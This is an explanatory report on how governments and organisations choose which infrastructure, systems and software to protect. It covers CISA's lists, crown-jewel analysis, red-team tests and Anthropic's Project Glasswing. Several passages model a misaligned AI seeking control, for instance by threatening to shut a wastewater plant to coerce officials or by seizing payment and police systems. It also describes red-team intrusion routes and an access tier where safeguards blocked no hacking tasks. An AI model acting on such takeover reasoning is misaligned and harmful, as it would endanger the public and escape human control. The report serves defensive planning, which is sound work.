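The list partly reflects which states had the staff and the motive to nominate assets. Listed assets make up about 10% of the formula the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses for its state security grants, which CISA officials said encouraged states and cities to nominate borderline sites. Other states didn't take part because preparing a nomination took too much work or expertise they didn't have. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories submitted anything in any year from 2017 to 2021.

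Officials did find the list useful when a hurricane was approaching. They searched it for assets in the storm's path and asked regional staff to monitor those assets. This works because the storm's path narrows the list. A cyberattack has no such path, so officials would have to narrow the list themselves.

Some at CISA thought their time would be better spent elsewhere, but the 2007 law required the agency to keep the list.

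### Fifty-five functions

In 2019 CISA tried starting from what society needs done instead of from what it owns. It published 55 National Critical Functions, which it defines as functions of government and business so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Functions | Examples |
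|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Operate the core telecommunications network; provide satellite access |
| Distribute | 9 | Transmit electricity; transport cargo by road |
| Manage | 24 | Conduct elections; provide medical care; clear and settle payments |
| Supply | 13 | Generate electricity; supply water; produce food |

CISA planned to divide each function into subfunctions, then trace the systems and assets behind them, as in the water example. By October 2021, its analysts had finished the subfunctions for all 55 functions and the first version of the Risk Architecture Tool, which shows how the functions depend on one another. In 2022, GAO found that they were still working on the systems and assets. Defenders need that work to know which building or server to guard.

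CISA could already use the framework to work out where a failure would spread. In May 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company, which carries fuel to much of the south-eastern United States, temporarily shut its pipeline after criminals attacked the company. CISA's analysts traced what would happen if the shutdown lasted. Refineries on the Gulf Coast would fill their storage tanks and have to slow down or stop. The Plantation Pipeline, which runs alongside part of Colonial's route, was already at or near capacity. Trucks could take some of the fuel, but there were too few qualified drivers. The analysts were examining what could substitute for the pipeline and when the substitutes would run out, a question the planners of the Schweinfurt raids had misjudged.

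An asset list handles dependencies like these poorly because it rates the importance of each site individually. To work from a list of functions, analysts have to look across industries. A commission on biological threats found that providing medical care depended on ten sectors besides health care, including energy, water and chemicals. Functions also change more slowly than the assets behind them, so a list of functions is less likely to go out of date. A city will still need water in 30 years, whichever plants and software supply it. Focusing on the service also encourages planners to add spare suppliers.

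CISA's own field staff complained mainly that the framework didn't set priorities. Advisers in one region said that all 55 functions were treated as equally critical, so nobody could tell what to protect first. Seven of the 25 stakeholders GAO interviewed knew about the framework and supported it, but most were uninvolved, unaware or unsure what it was for. CISA answered that it had designed the framework to analyse national risks, and that people who ran local operations were the least likely to know about it. Yet the people who run local plants would have to do most of the protecting, and by CISA's own reckoning nearly 40% of the functions are local in nature, meaning that a disruption would not necessarily spread.

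Both sides have a point. The 55 functions cover most of what a modern society does, but a list that broad does little to narrow down what to defend. The "Supply water" entry alone covers every public water system in the country, so CISA would still need a short list of assets.

### Systemically important entities

In April 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 22, which required CISA to identify "systemically important entities", a level between functions and assets. These are organisations that own or control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm nationwide. The government would use the designation to help decide which companies received federal help and risk information, and where to apply security requirements.

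CISA had begun classifying systemically important companies by November 2021, according to Leishman (2021) in *Jen Easterly*. After the 2024 memorandum, CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* again described the work as begun. According to Executive Gov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*, agencies would first send CISA draft risk plans for their sectors. CISA would use these plans in a risk assessment covering all sectors and then produce the list from that assessment, so a delay at any step would hold up the later ones.

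The Trump administration changed course in March 2025, when the president ordered a review of the 2024 memorandum and called on state and local governments to take on more of the work. The order also required a national risk register by December 2025, but the Congressional Research Service could find no public copy in February 2026. Also in March 2025, DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies legal protection to discuss their weaknesses confidentially with officials. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the budget line for CISA's National Risk Management Center, which runs the functions framework, from $133.9 million to $36.4 million.

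Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the 2024 memorandum was still under review, that CISA had a 40% vacancy rate in key areas, and that the government had not finalised a national infrastructure protection plan since 2013. Montgomery criticises the administration's cuts, but he also blamed Congress and earlier administrations, and the lack of a new plan predates the cuts by many years.

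Some of the older machinery is coming back in a different form. DHS proposed a replacement for the advisory council in July 2026, as Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reported. In November, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that the agency had picked about 100 companies for talks on strengthening their systems. Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, describes how it chose them:

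1. A working group of government agencies identified companies that provide the functions most important to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence.
2. CISA compared these with five to six years of intelligence on what hostile hackers seemed to value, such as where they had already planted themselves for later use.
3. Companies that appeared on both lists went into the first round of talks.

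This is close to what the 2024 memorandum asked for, though Andersen did not present the companies as systemically important entities. It also supplies the ranking that the 55 functions lacked. Requiring a company to be on both lists makes sense against foreign states, which often return to the same kinds of target. It makes less sense against a misaligned AI, which has no five-year record to study. A company that such an AI would find useful, but that no foreign intelligence service has targeted, would be excluded at the second step.

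Andersen also said that 100 was only a start. If a port is important, CISA also needs to talk to its energy and telecommunications suppliers. If each of the 100 companies depended on five companies outside the list, and none of them shared these dependencies, CISA would need to talk to 600 companies. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 2 November makes risky interdependencies a focus for fiscal year 2027.

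As of December 2026, the American lists stand as follows:

| List | What it contains | Position |
|---|---|---|
| National Asset Database | Assets, mostly nominated by states; 77,069 in 2006 | Set up in law in 2007 |
| Prioritised list | 1,404 assets in 2021, 88 of them in Level 1 | Classified; the 2007 law requires yearly updates |
| National Critical Functions | 55 functions | Published in 2019; the administration sought deep cuts to the centre that runs the framework |
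| Systemically important entities | Companies and other organisations | No public list; the memorandum behind it was under review in April 2026 |
| Companies for CISA's talks | About 100 companies | Talks under way in November 2026 |

These programmes have changed faster than most of the infrastructure they cover. CSC 2.0 (2026), a project that tracks the recommendations of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully implemented had since lost that status.

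### Change Healthcare

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a part of UnitedHealth Group that few patients had heard of. The company passed claims and payments between insurers and the hospitals, doctors and pharmacies they paid. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year and, according to press reports, around half of American medical claims.

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that on 12 February the attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, so it required no proof of identity beyond the password. The attackers moved through the company's systems, copied data, and nine days later released ransomware, which scrambled files so the company could not use them. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the attack from spreading and paid a $22 million ransom.

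Hospitals kept treating patients but had trouble getting paid. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March:

- 94% reported financial harm.
- 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment.
- A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue.
- About two-thirds said it was difficult to switch to another clearing company.

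Change Healthcare was a chokepoint because too few hospitals could switch quickly to the substitutes that existed. Many had no other ready way to send their claims, whereas Germany had stocks of bearings to use while it rebuilt.

No public list had named Change as critical. The prioritised list is classified, so outsiders can't rule out that Change was on it, but Change fits the criteria badly. Level 1 requires an asset to pass two thresholds. The attack caused enormous economic loss, but it did not force an evacuation, and any deaths from delayed care would be hard to call "prompt". Change might have fit better as a systemically important entity, but President Biden did not sign the memorandum until two months after the attack.

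The functions framework came closest to identifying Change Healthcare. Its functions include clearing payments, providing insurance, maintaining access to medical records and providing medical care, and Change was involved in all four. An analyst who had traced any of these functions to the companies that support it should have found Change. But CISA had not finished tracing functions to companies when GAO reviewed its work in 2022.

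Another part of the government already knew how central Change was. In February 2022, the Justice Department sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying the company, partly because so much of rival insurers' data passed through it. A court allowed the purchase that September. The lawsuit was about competition, but security planners could also have used its evidence to decide where to look. Governments can fail to identify a critical company because the people who know it matters are not the ones drawing up the list.

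### How Europe and Britain designate suppliers

The American lists mostly determine who gets attention and help. Security improvements depend largely on companies volunteering to make them, although regulators set binding rules in some industries. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study that found a company's own costs and benefits were the most important factor in how much it spent on reducing risk. Many owners also believed that the government would, or should, cover the wider costs to society if terrorists attacked their sites. A company like Change can be worth much more to the country than to its shareholders, and a purely voluntary system gives it little reason to spend more on security than its shareholders' interests justify.

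The European Union has gone further in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors can designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they published their first list of 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and make recommendations. If a company refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months.

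The Europeans also have a better way of finding candidates. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and give them to supervisors, who can combine them to see which suppliers many firms use. The American asset lists relied on voluntary nominations from states, which cannot see who supplies whom across the country. A supplier's own suppliers can be hard to trace even with registers, but registers would probably have exposed a company in Change's position.

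An outage in October 2025 showed why cloud companies are obvious candidates. According to Montgomery, a misconfiguration in one Amazon Web Services region, with no attacker involved, disrupted banks, airlines, phone companies and messaging apps. Until such an outage, each customer can see only its own reliance on the supplier.

The EU's finance law doesn't cover hospitals, but its Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers 11 sectors, including health, energy and water. The directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Each government makes its own choices, so the results may vary between countries, much as they did between American states.

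The United Kingdom has similar powers but has been slower to use them. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, set out a wider power for regulators to designate critical suppliers to essential services, including health care. Ministers had in mind the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The attack forced the hospitals to postpone operations and appointments.

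Designation gives officials a reason to inspect a supplier and some power to make it improve, but it does not create a substitute. The European tests still cover what happens if the supplier fails, and supervisors do not ask what someone could do by quietly controlling it.

### Functions that give control

CISA groups the functions by the kind of activity involved, not by what an intruder could gain from controlling them. Sorting a few by gain shows how much they differ:

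| Function | Effect of stopping it | What covert control could give |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct elections | Delays or discredits a vote | Influence over who governs |
| Enforce law | Leaves crimes uninvestigated | Police files, and influence over whom the police pursue |
| Provide identity management | Locks people out of their accounts | The ability to pose as a trusted person |
| Clear and settle payments | Holds up trade and wages | Money, and knowledge of who pays whom |
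| Manage wastewater | Spreads pollution and disease | Little beyond the threat of stopping it |
| Store fuel | Causes shortages | Little beyond the threat of stopping it |

By a rough count, about a quarter of the 55 functions relate directly to gaining power. They include the first four in the table, as well as operating government, supporting defence, running core networks, protecting sensitive information, supplying information technology and managing cyber incidents. Most of the others matter mainly because losing them would cause harm.

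The division is imprecise. An AI that controlled a city's wastewater plant could threaten to shut it down unless officials did what it wanted. Operators could end the threat, leaving only a temporary disruption, if they were able to disconnect the plant and run it by hand. CISA's talks with its 100 companies include assessments of how they would isolate their systems and recover. This preparation helps less with elections or police files, where an intruder may have got what it wanted before anyone thinks to disconnect the system. Some functions that offer little control over people, such as generating electricity, could still be essential to an AI.

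The Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon showed that attackers can gain control without disrupting service. Montgomery says they entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. They compromised networks that support court-approved wiretaps and stole recordings of calls between senior officials, while customers could still make calls. For anyone seeking power, knowing what officials say in private and whom the police are listening to could be far more useful than causing a blackout.

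The list of functions also has gaps for someone trying to prevent a takeover. It dates from 2019 and has no separate entry for developing AI. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the government to make AI its own sector. The list also has a single entry, "Operate government", that covers offices that command soldiers or control budgets along with offices that issue fishing licences. Someone trying to prevent a takeover would want that entry broken down before most of the others.

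Federal spending has not followed the division between control and disruption either. Conducting elections is among the functions most closely tied to power, yet in March 2025 the administration cancelled federal funding for the centre through which election offices share warnings about cyberattacks.

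## Crown jewels: protecting the few systems an organisation cannot lose

When a government designates a company or plant as critical, its managers still have to decide which of their computers to defend first. On 25 November 2026 the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a trade group for infrastructure operators, told chief executives to prioritise their assets and test their response to and recovery from an attack (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). The consultancy BCG puts prioritising crown jewels first in its list of five things chief executives should do about cybersecurity in the age of AI.

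The alliance's advice followed a wave of attacks known as "Black October". In *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI advantage*, Hengesbaugh cites a *Wall Street Journal* article on how AI lets hackers attack old software and forgotten systems faster than any human security team can respond. Forgotten systems make it hard to rank assets, because managers can't rank a computer they don't know they have.

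The strategy should still work better inside one organisation than across a country. Staff can ask the people who use each system what would happen without it, and they can hire testers to try to break in. Some of those tests are public, and they are good evidence on whether guarded systems withstand attack.

### Mapping a small waterworks

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed a method called Crown Jewels Analysis and has used it since the late 2000s. Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, apply it to plants such as power and cooling systems, while Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, applies it to hospitals. Analysts build a map with four layers. For an invented town water utility, it might begin like this:

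1. *Mission objectives.* Senior managers name the few things the organisation exists to do, typically three to six. The utility must supply safe water, keep up the pressure in the fire hydrants and bill its customers.
2. *Operational tasks.* These are the activities each objective needs. To supply safe water, operators have to keep the chlorine at the right level. To keep up the pressure, they have to keep the water tower full.
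3. *System functions.* These are what the technology must do so that people can carry out the tasks, such as adjusting the chlorine pump or reading the level in the tower.
4. *Assets.* These are the devices, software and data behind the functions, such as the chlorine controller, the control server and the operators' workstations.

Fitzpatrick's hospital maps typically have 20–100 tasks, 25–125 functions and 40–200 assets.

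Staff then score every link between the layers. A link scores 95 if losing the lower item would make the upper one fail, and 70 if the upper one would suffer even with a workaround. It scores 30 if staff have a documented workaround and have trained to use it, and 0 if the loss would make no difference. Staff can read the map downward from an objective to see everything it depends on, or upward from an asset to see what would stop if that asset failed. An asset is a crown jewel if its failure would make a major objective fail.

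The method also produces an average importance for each asset, which can mislead. Suppose the utility's managers weight safe water at 0.5, pressure at 0.3 and billing at 0.2, and, for simplicity, staff score assets directly against these objectives. A records server that stores sensor and meter readings scores 70 on all three, so its average is 70. The chlorine controller scores 95 on safe water and 0 on the others, so its average is 47.5. The records server ranks higher, but only losing the chlorine controller would stop the utility from doing one of its main jobs. Fitzpatrick warns that the averages don't measure impact by themselves. The analysts therefore use software that simulates the failure of each asset and follows the effects up the map, which can reveal that a little-used asset is critical.

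Staff might miss the utility's login server. It checks everyone's password, but it sits in the office and the office computer technician looks after it, so no one at the plant thinks of it as waterworks equipment. Then an analyst asks an operator, "If nobody could log in, could you still change the chlorine dose?" The operator realises that the control software sends every password to the office for checking. Without the login server, the operators can't adjust the chlorine or start the pumps from the control room, and the clerks can't send bills. If the utility has too few staff to run the plant by hand for long, all three objectives fail.

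Kertzner and colleagues include checking users' identities among the functions that analysts should map. They also point out that knowledge of the crown jewels is often spread across several jobs, and that often no one person understands everything that depends on an asset.

Carter and Kertzner (2023), in *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems*, warn that people who have run a system for years may have fixed and mistaken ideas about what is critical. They recommend asking staff about one link at a time instead of asking them to name the most important systems. The method also needs inventories and network diagrams, which many organisations lack.

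As in the four-line electricity grid, testing one asset at a time would miss the effect of losing several together, such as two pumps that back each other up. Kertzner and colleagues describe a version of the method that can simulate simultaneous failures. This is much easier here than on a national grid, because even a map with 200 assets has only 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, which an ordinary computer can check.

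More seriously, the scores can miss the harm an intruder could do by controlling a system. Suppose the utility responds to the analysis by storing backup passwords in the control room. Losing the login server is now an inconvenience with a rehearsed workaround, so its links score 30 and it is no longer a crown jewel. But the backup passwords do nothing to stop an intruder who controls the server from posing as any operator. MITRE's definition of a crown jewel does cover a device that fails "to perform as intended", so analysts could take this into account. They would also have to ask what someone could do with each asset while it seemed to be working normally.

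### High Value Assets and three tests

The US government applies the same idea to its civilian agencies. After hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, a theft that came to light in 2015, the White House told agencies to identify their High Value Assets and give them extra protection. Under a December 2018 memorandum, an agency can designate a system because its information is valuable, because the agency can't do its essential work without it, or because it helps keep the wider federal network secure. The last reason could cover a login server, even if it has a good backup.

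CISA runs red-team assessments, in which its own staff play the part of hostile hackers and try to reach an organisation's most sensitive systems. It published three detailed reports in 2023 and 2024:

| | Large infrastructure organisation (report of February 2023) | Large federal agency (July 2024) | Infrastructure organisation (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | Five months, then three working with staff | About three months |
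| How far the testers got | Workstations next to two sensitive systems | Several High Value Assets, and a computer at a partner agency | Several sensitive systems, but not the network of industrial control devices |
| What stopped or slowed them | A second login check at one system; lack of time at the other | Nothing stopped them at the High Value Assets | Staff who removed much of their access; no path to the control devices |
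| What staff noticed | Nothing until the testers became deliberately noisy, and little then | Scattered signs, but no full investigation | Much of the activity on one part of the network, after a tip from CISA |

The infrastructure organisation that CISA (2023) tested had good outer defences. The testers found no easy way in through its more than three million internet addresses, so they tricked employees by email. Once inside, they took over the server that managed the organisation's workstations and used it to reach the computers of people who worked with the two sensitive systems. They could not get into one of these systems because it required a second proof of identity. When the test ended, they had what looked like a workable plan for getting into the other.

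The testers then made 13 attempts to provoke a reaction, and ten drew none. In the other three cases, staff isolated a computer for investigation, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four users reported what looked like ransomware. CISA considered this organisation's security mature. The testers did not get into its sensitive systems, mainly because of one login check and a deadline, but an intruder without a deadline could have kept trying.

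The agency in the July 2024 report did worse. The testers reached several High Value Assets, and CISA says that none of the sensitive servers they reached had any noticeable additional protection. The agency had apparently identified its crown jewels but protected them no better than its other systems. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that designating a system as critical is separate from protecting it.

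The agency's account management system blocked some of the testers' usual methods, but they got around it partly by using accounts that nobody had enrolled in it. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network, but the security team didn't know about their investigation. After five months, the testers told the security team what they had been doing.

Defenders resisted most effectively in the third test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* says the testers got in through a back door on a web server running outdated software. The back door was probably left over from an earlier outside security test. The organisation's security staff had warned about the software, but its managers had accepted the risk. CISA reported the weakness as soon as the testers had used it, and the organisation's staff began to hunt for intruders. Over several weeks they cut off much of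 the testers' access, leaving them with only four machines. The testers still reached some of the sensitive systems. The two sides eventually agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the testers and just watch, so no one knows how the test would have ended otherwise.

The testers had taken over a server that managed other machines and used it to reach six sensitive systems. In a real attack, the defenders would have had to shut that server down, which would have caused downtime for hundreds of systems, including sensitive ones.

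The three tests may not be typical, because the sample is small and CISA chose to publish them for their lessons. They also took place before attackers had today's AI. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, describes attackers using AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up. But defenders have AI too, and the staff could have seen much of what they missed by reading the logs.

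The tests also suggest that defenders may not find the crown jewels before an intruder does. In the first, the testers used public information to work out where the two sensitive systems were and which staff looked after them. They later found network diagrams on one administrator's computer. A map of the crown jewels would help an intruder even more, so the organisation has to protect the map as well.

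### How the guarded set grows

In all three tests, the testers got in through something nobody would have listed as a crown jewel, such as an employee's email, an unpatched web server or a leftover back door. They then moved towards the sensitive systems by using whatever those systems trusted. Criminals did much the same at Change Healthcare, where they started with one stolen login.

To protect a crown jewel, a defender also has to protect every computer or account that can change it or log in to it. The same applies to everything that can change or log in to those, so the defender has to keep extending the list until there is nothing left to add.

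Suppose the invented water utility has 60 computers and two crown jewels, the chlorine controller and the control server:

- The operators' two workstations, the login server and the server that installs software on every machine can all change the crown jewels, which brings the set to six.
- The office technician manages the login server from a laptop, which makes seven.
- The technician also uses the same powerful account to fix colleagues' computers, and leaves a reusable copy of the login details on 30 of them. An intruder who takes over any of those computers could find the details and use them, so the set is now 37.
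- The company that maintains the pumps can connect remotely. Its own computers belong in the set too, and the utility has no idea how many it has.

The utility began with two systems to guard and now has to guard more than half of its network, plus part of another company's. Most of the growth came from one person's habit, which would not appear on a map of what the waterworks needs to run.

Real networks have the same problem. In the first infrastructure organisation, the testers found 52 recently active machines that stored reusable login details for anyone who had connected to them. The organisation in the November 2024 report had 42 machines configured the same way, and CISA says breaking into any of them could have helped an intruder take over more of the network. CISA also concluded from the first test that organisations should treat the systems that manage their computers as High Value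 Assets, because a single management system can control thousands of machines.

Growth weakens protection faster than it might seem, because each new member brings another way in and also takes a share of the money. The budget example from the first section, with its 1,000 units to spend, gives a sense of scale. Suppose that breaking into any guarded system leads to the crown jewels, and that the attacker tries each of them once:

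| Systems in the guarded set | Units spent on each | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% |

A set ten times as large is almost 100 times as likely to fail. Concentrating the money on the 100 systems that matter is still better than spreading it over all 1,000, which would give the attacker a 63% chance of breaching at least one of those 100.

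Links to other organisations are the hardest part of the guarded set to identify. The testers at the federal agency used its connection to one partner agency to reach a computer at a second. CISA notes that organisations rarely test such paths, because different bodies own the networks, legal agreements hinder testing and suppliers reveal little about their systems. A utility can tell its technician to change a habit, but it may be unable to find out who can log in to its supplier's computers. If a company lets an AI agent administer its systems, the agent belongs in the guarded set too.

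### Keeping the set small

Defenders can answer that they control the size of the set. The technician could use the powerful account on one dedicated laptop and an ordinary account for everything else, which would bring the utility's set back down to seven computers and the supplier. The federal agency removed more than 30% of the accounts its software used to log in to other systems, because it didn't need them. These changes cost much less than guarding 37 computers well.

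Isolation goes further, because an intruder can't use office computers, however many they hold, to reach control equipment that no connection leads to. The November 2024 test offers some support. The testers controlled much of the organisation's main network and looked for a path to the network that held the control devices, but never found one. They had also taken over workstations that administrators used on other, more sensitive networks. They waited several weeks for someone to connect one of these workstations to those networks, but as far as they could tell, that never gave them a way in.

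The isolation was not perfect, though. The testers reached a database of control-device readings that managers used to make decisions, and they could have altered such data. They also got into a screen that showed the equipment's status and alarms, but did not pursue it because they had little time left. An operator who sees false readings may turn the wrong valve, so isolating a control system also means protecting the information that comes out of it.

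Permanent isolation is inconvenient because the utility needs meter readings for its bills and the pump company needs to install updates. Through its CI Fortify initiative, CISA therefore asks operators to prepare to disconnect in an emergency. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, operators should plan to cut their control systems off from business and outside networks, and to recover any systems that intruders have compromised. The plan has to work even if phone companies, internet providers and suppliers can't be trusted and intruders are already in the control network. If intruders are already there, disconnecting would stop them from sending new commands but wouldn't remove any harmful software they had left behind. Disconnecting also depends on someone noticing the attack in time, which the staff in the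 first two tests didn't do.

Engineers can sometimes shrink the set without relying on anyone to notice. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get in, and it has four stages:

1. Managers and engineers choose the few outcomes that the organisation could not tolerate.
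2. They trace everything those outcomes depend on, including staff and suppliers.
3. They work out how an attacker would use these systems to bring the outcomes about.
4. They change the plant so that the attack can't succeed, if possible by removing the digital path altogether.

At the water utility, one intolerable outcome might be a poisonous dose of chlorine. The engineers could replace the chlorine pump with a smaller one that can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. They would then no longer need to guard the login server, the control server or the workstations to prevent an overdose, because an intruder who took over all of them still couldn't cause one. The intruder could still switch the chlorine off, so the engineers would need a separate safeguard, perhaps an independent sensor that closes a valve when the chlorine falls too low.

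The smaller pump is the strongest protection in the case because it doesn't depend on secrecy, alert staff or a trustworthy supplier. This approach suits machines into which engineers can build physical limits. It does much less for a personnel database, a payments system or a minister's email account, which are useful only when people can reach them and have no comparable physical limit. An AI that sought lasting control would probably value those systems more than the power to poison a town. Even at the waterworks, the smaller pump prevents a poisoning, but whoever controls the plant can still run it.

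## Critical software: giving its maintainers the strongest AI first

The software on a waterworks' login server usually comes from a company or volunteer group that also supplies thousands of other organisations. A flaw in that code can let an intruder into all of them, as the PaperCut break-ins showed, but a single repair, or patch, can fix the flaw for everyone who installs it. Defenders can therefore concentrate on widely used code instead of mapping each organisation's most important systems. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic put this into practice by giving its strongest model to people who maintain such code before releasing it to anyone else.

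### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company expected other developers to have similar models soon, and feared that some users would use them for attacks.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the device maker Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It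 picked most of the partners because so many others run their code, whereas CISA bases its lists on whose failure would do the most harm.

The model soon found flaws that people had missed for years. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Six weeks later Anthropic published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. In open-source code, Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not back up with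 details. Anthropic had already explained that publishing a flaw before users have a fix would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders relying on numbers from the company that sells the model.

In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October the count of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000, with another 5,500 from scans of open-source code, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Anthropic based these figures on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. However, the figures are for flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had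 not yet reduced the risk enough.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that both companies give businesses and governments free AI for defence because they worry that criminals might otherwise get such tools first. Google has joined Glasswing and also has its own agent for finding flaws, Big Sleep. A company that runs an agent itself and passes on the results doesn't have to decide whom to trust with it, but it can then check only as much as its own staff can handle.

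### Who should get access

Policy researchers call this practice differential access. It means deciding who can use an AI with strong hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They worry that a blanket refusal to help with hacking also stops a hospital's security staff from testing their own network. Criminals and foreign intelligence services may still steal a model, build one, or use a free one that is slightly behind the best.

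A developer has three broad options, depending on how dangerous the model is:

- **Promote access.** The developer opens a lower-risk model to everyone and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with subsidies.
- **Manage access.** The developer checks who its users are and controls what each of them can do with the model.
- **Deny by default.** The developer gives the most dangerous models to a few carefully vetted defenders, or in the extreme case only to governments. Others may get a weaker tool based on the model.

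Glasswing began close to the last option. In October 2026 Anthropic moved towards managed access with the three tiers described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). One tier is for defensive work, and another also allows authorised attacks on a client's systems. The third has the fewest safeguards and took in the existing Glasswing members.

The Hacker News describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, across the access tiers. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary customers, 46 for the defensive tier, and none for the second tier. In the second tier, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Anyone who gets into that tier by deceiving Anthropic or stealing a member's login therefore has the model's full ability on tasks like these.

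To choose recipients, the developer first decides what it wants to protect. It then considers how much other people depend on each candidate, and whether the candidate can use the model well and keep it secure. Both criteria favor a big cloud company over a small shop, which may get nothing directly under managed access.

A town waterworks is a harder case for early access, because thousands of people depend on it but it may have no security staff. Giving it a powerful model would do little good if nobody there could act on the results. Supporters of differential access would help it indirectly, through subsidies, government programmes or security firms that use the model on its behalf. A trusted operator could also use the model to run test attacks on the waterworks' systems and report what it found, without handing over the model.

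Anthropic adopted a version of this in October, six months after Glasswing began. Its infrastructure programme works through 11 firms, including the industrial security company Dragos and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. Johnson adds that Anthropic has offered models and technical help to more than half of American states. Starting with big suppliers makes sense if their repairs reach everyone else, but the waterworks still has to wait for them.

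### From a flaw to an installed fix

A repair reaches the waterworks in four steps:

1. **Choose the code.** Glasswing partners scan their own software. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects on which much of the internet relies.
2. **Find the flaws.** The model reads the code, looks for mistakes and often writes an exploit, a program that uses a mistake to break in.
3. **Write the fix.** Someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and reports it. The software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, then write and test a patch.
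4. **Install it.** Everyone who runs the software has to update it.

AI has made the second step far faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a test called CyberGym, on which models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. People have struggled to keep up at the third step. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for reports and patches in open-source projects, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

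| Stage | By 22 May 2026 | By 2 November 2026 | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

By November, maintainers had 4,458 reports with no known patch. At about three patches a day, they would need nearly four years to clear them, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Many reports were also recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But these corrections are too small to explain the whole gap between reports and patches, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

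*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger are marked as fixed, compared with 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. By either count, maintainers have fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

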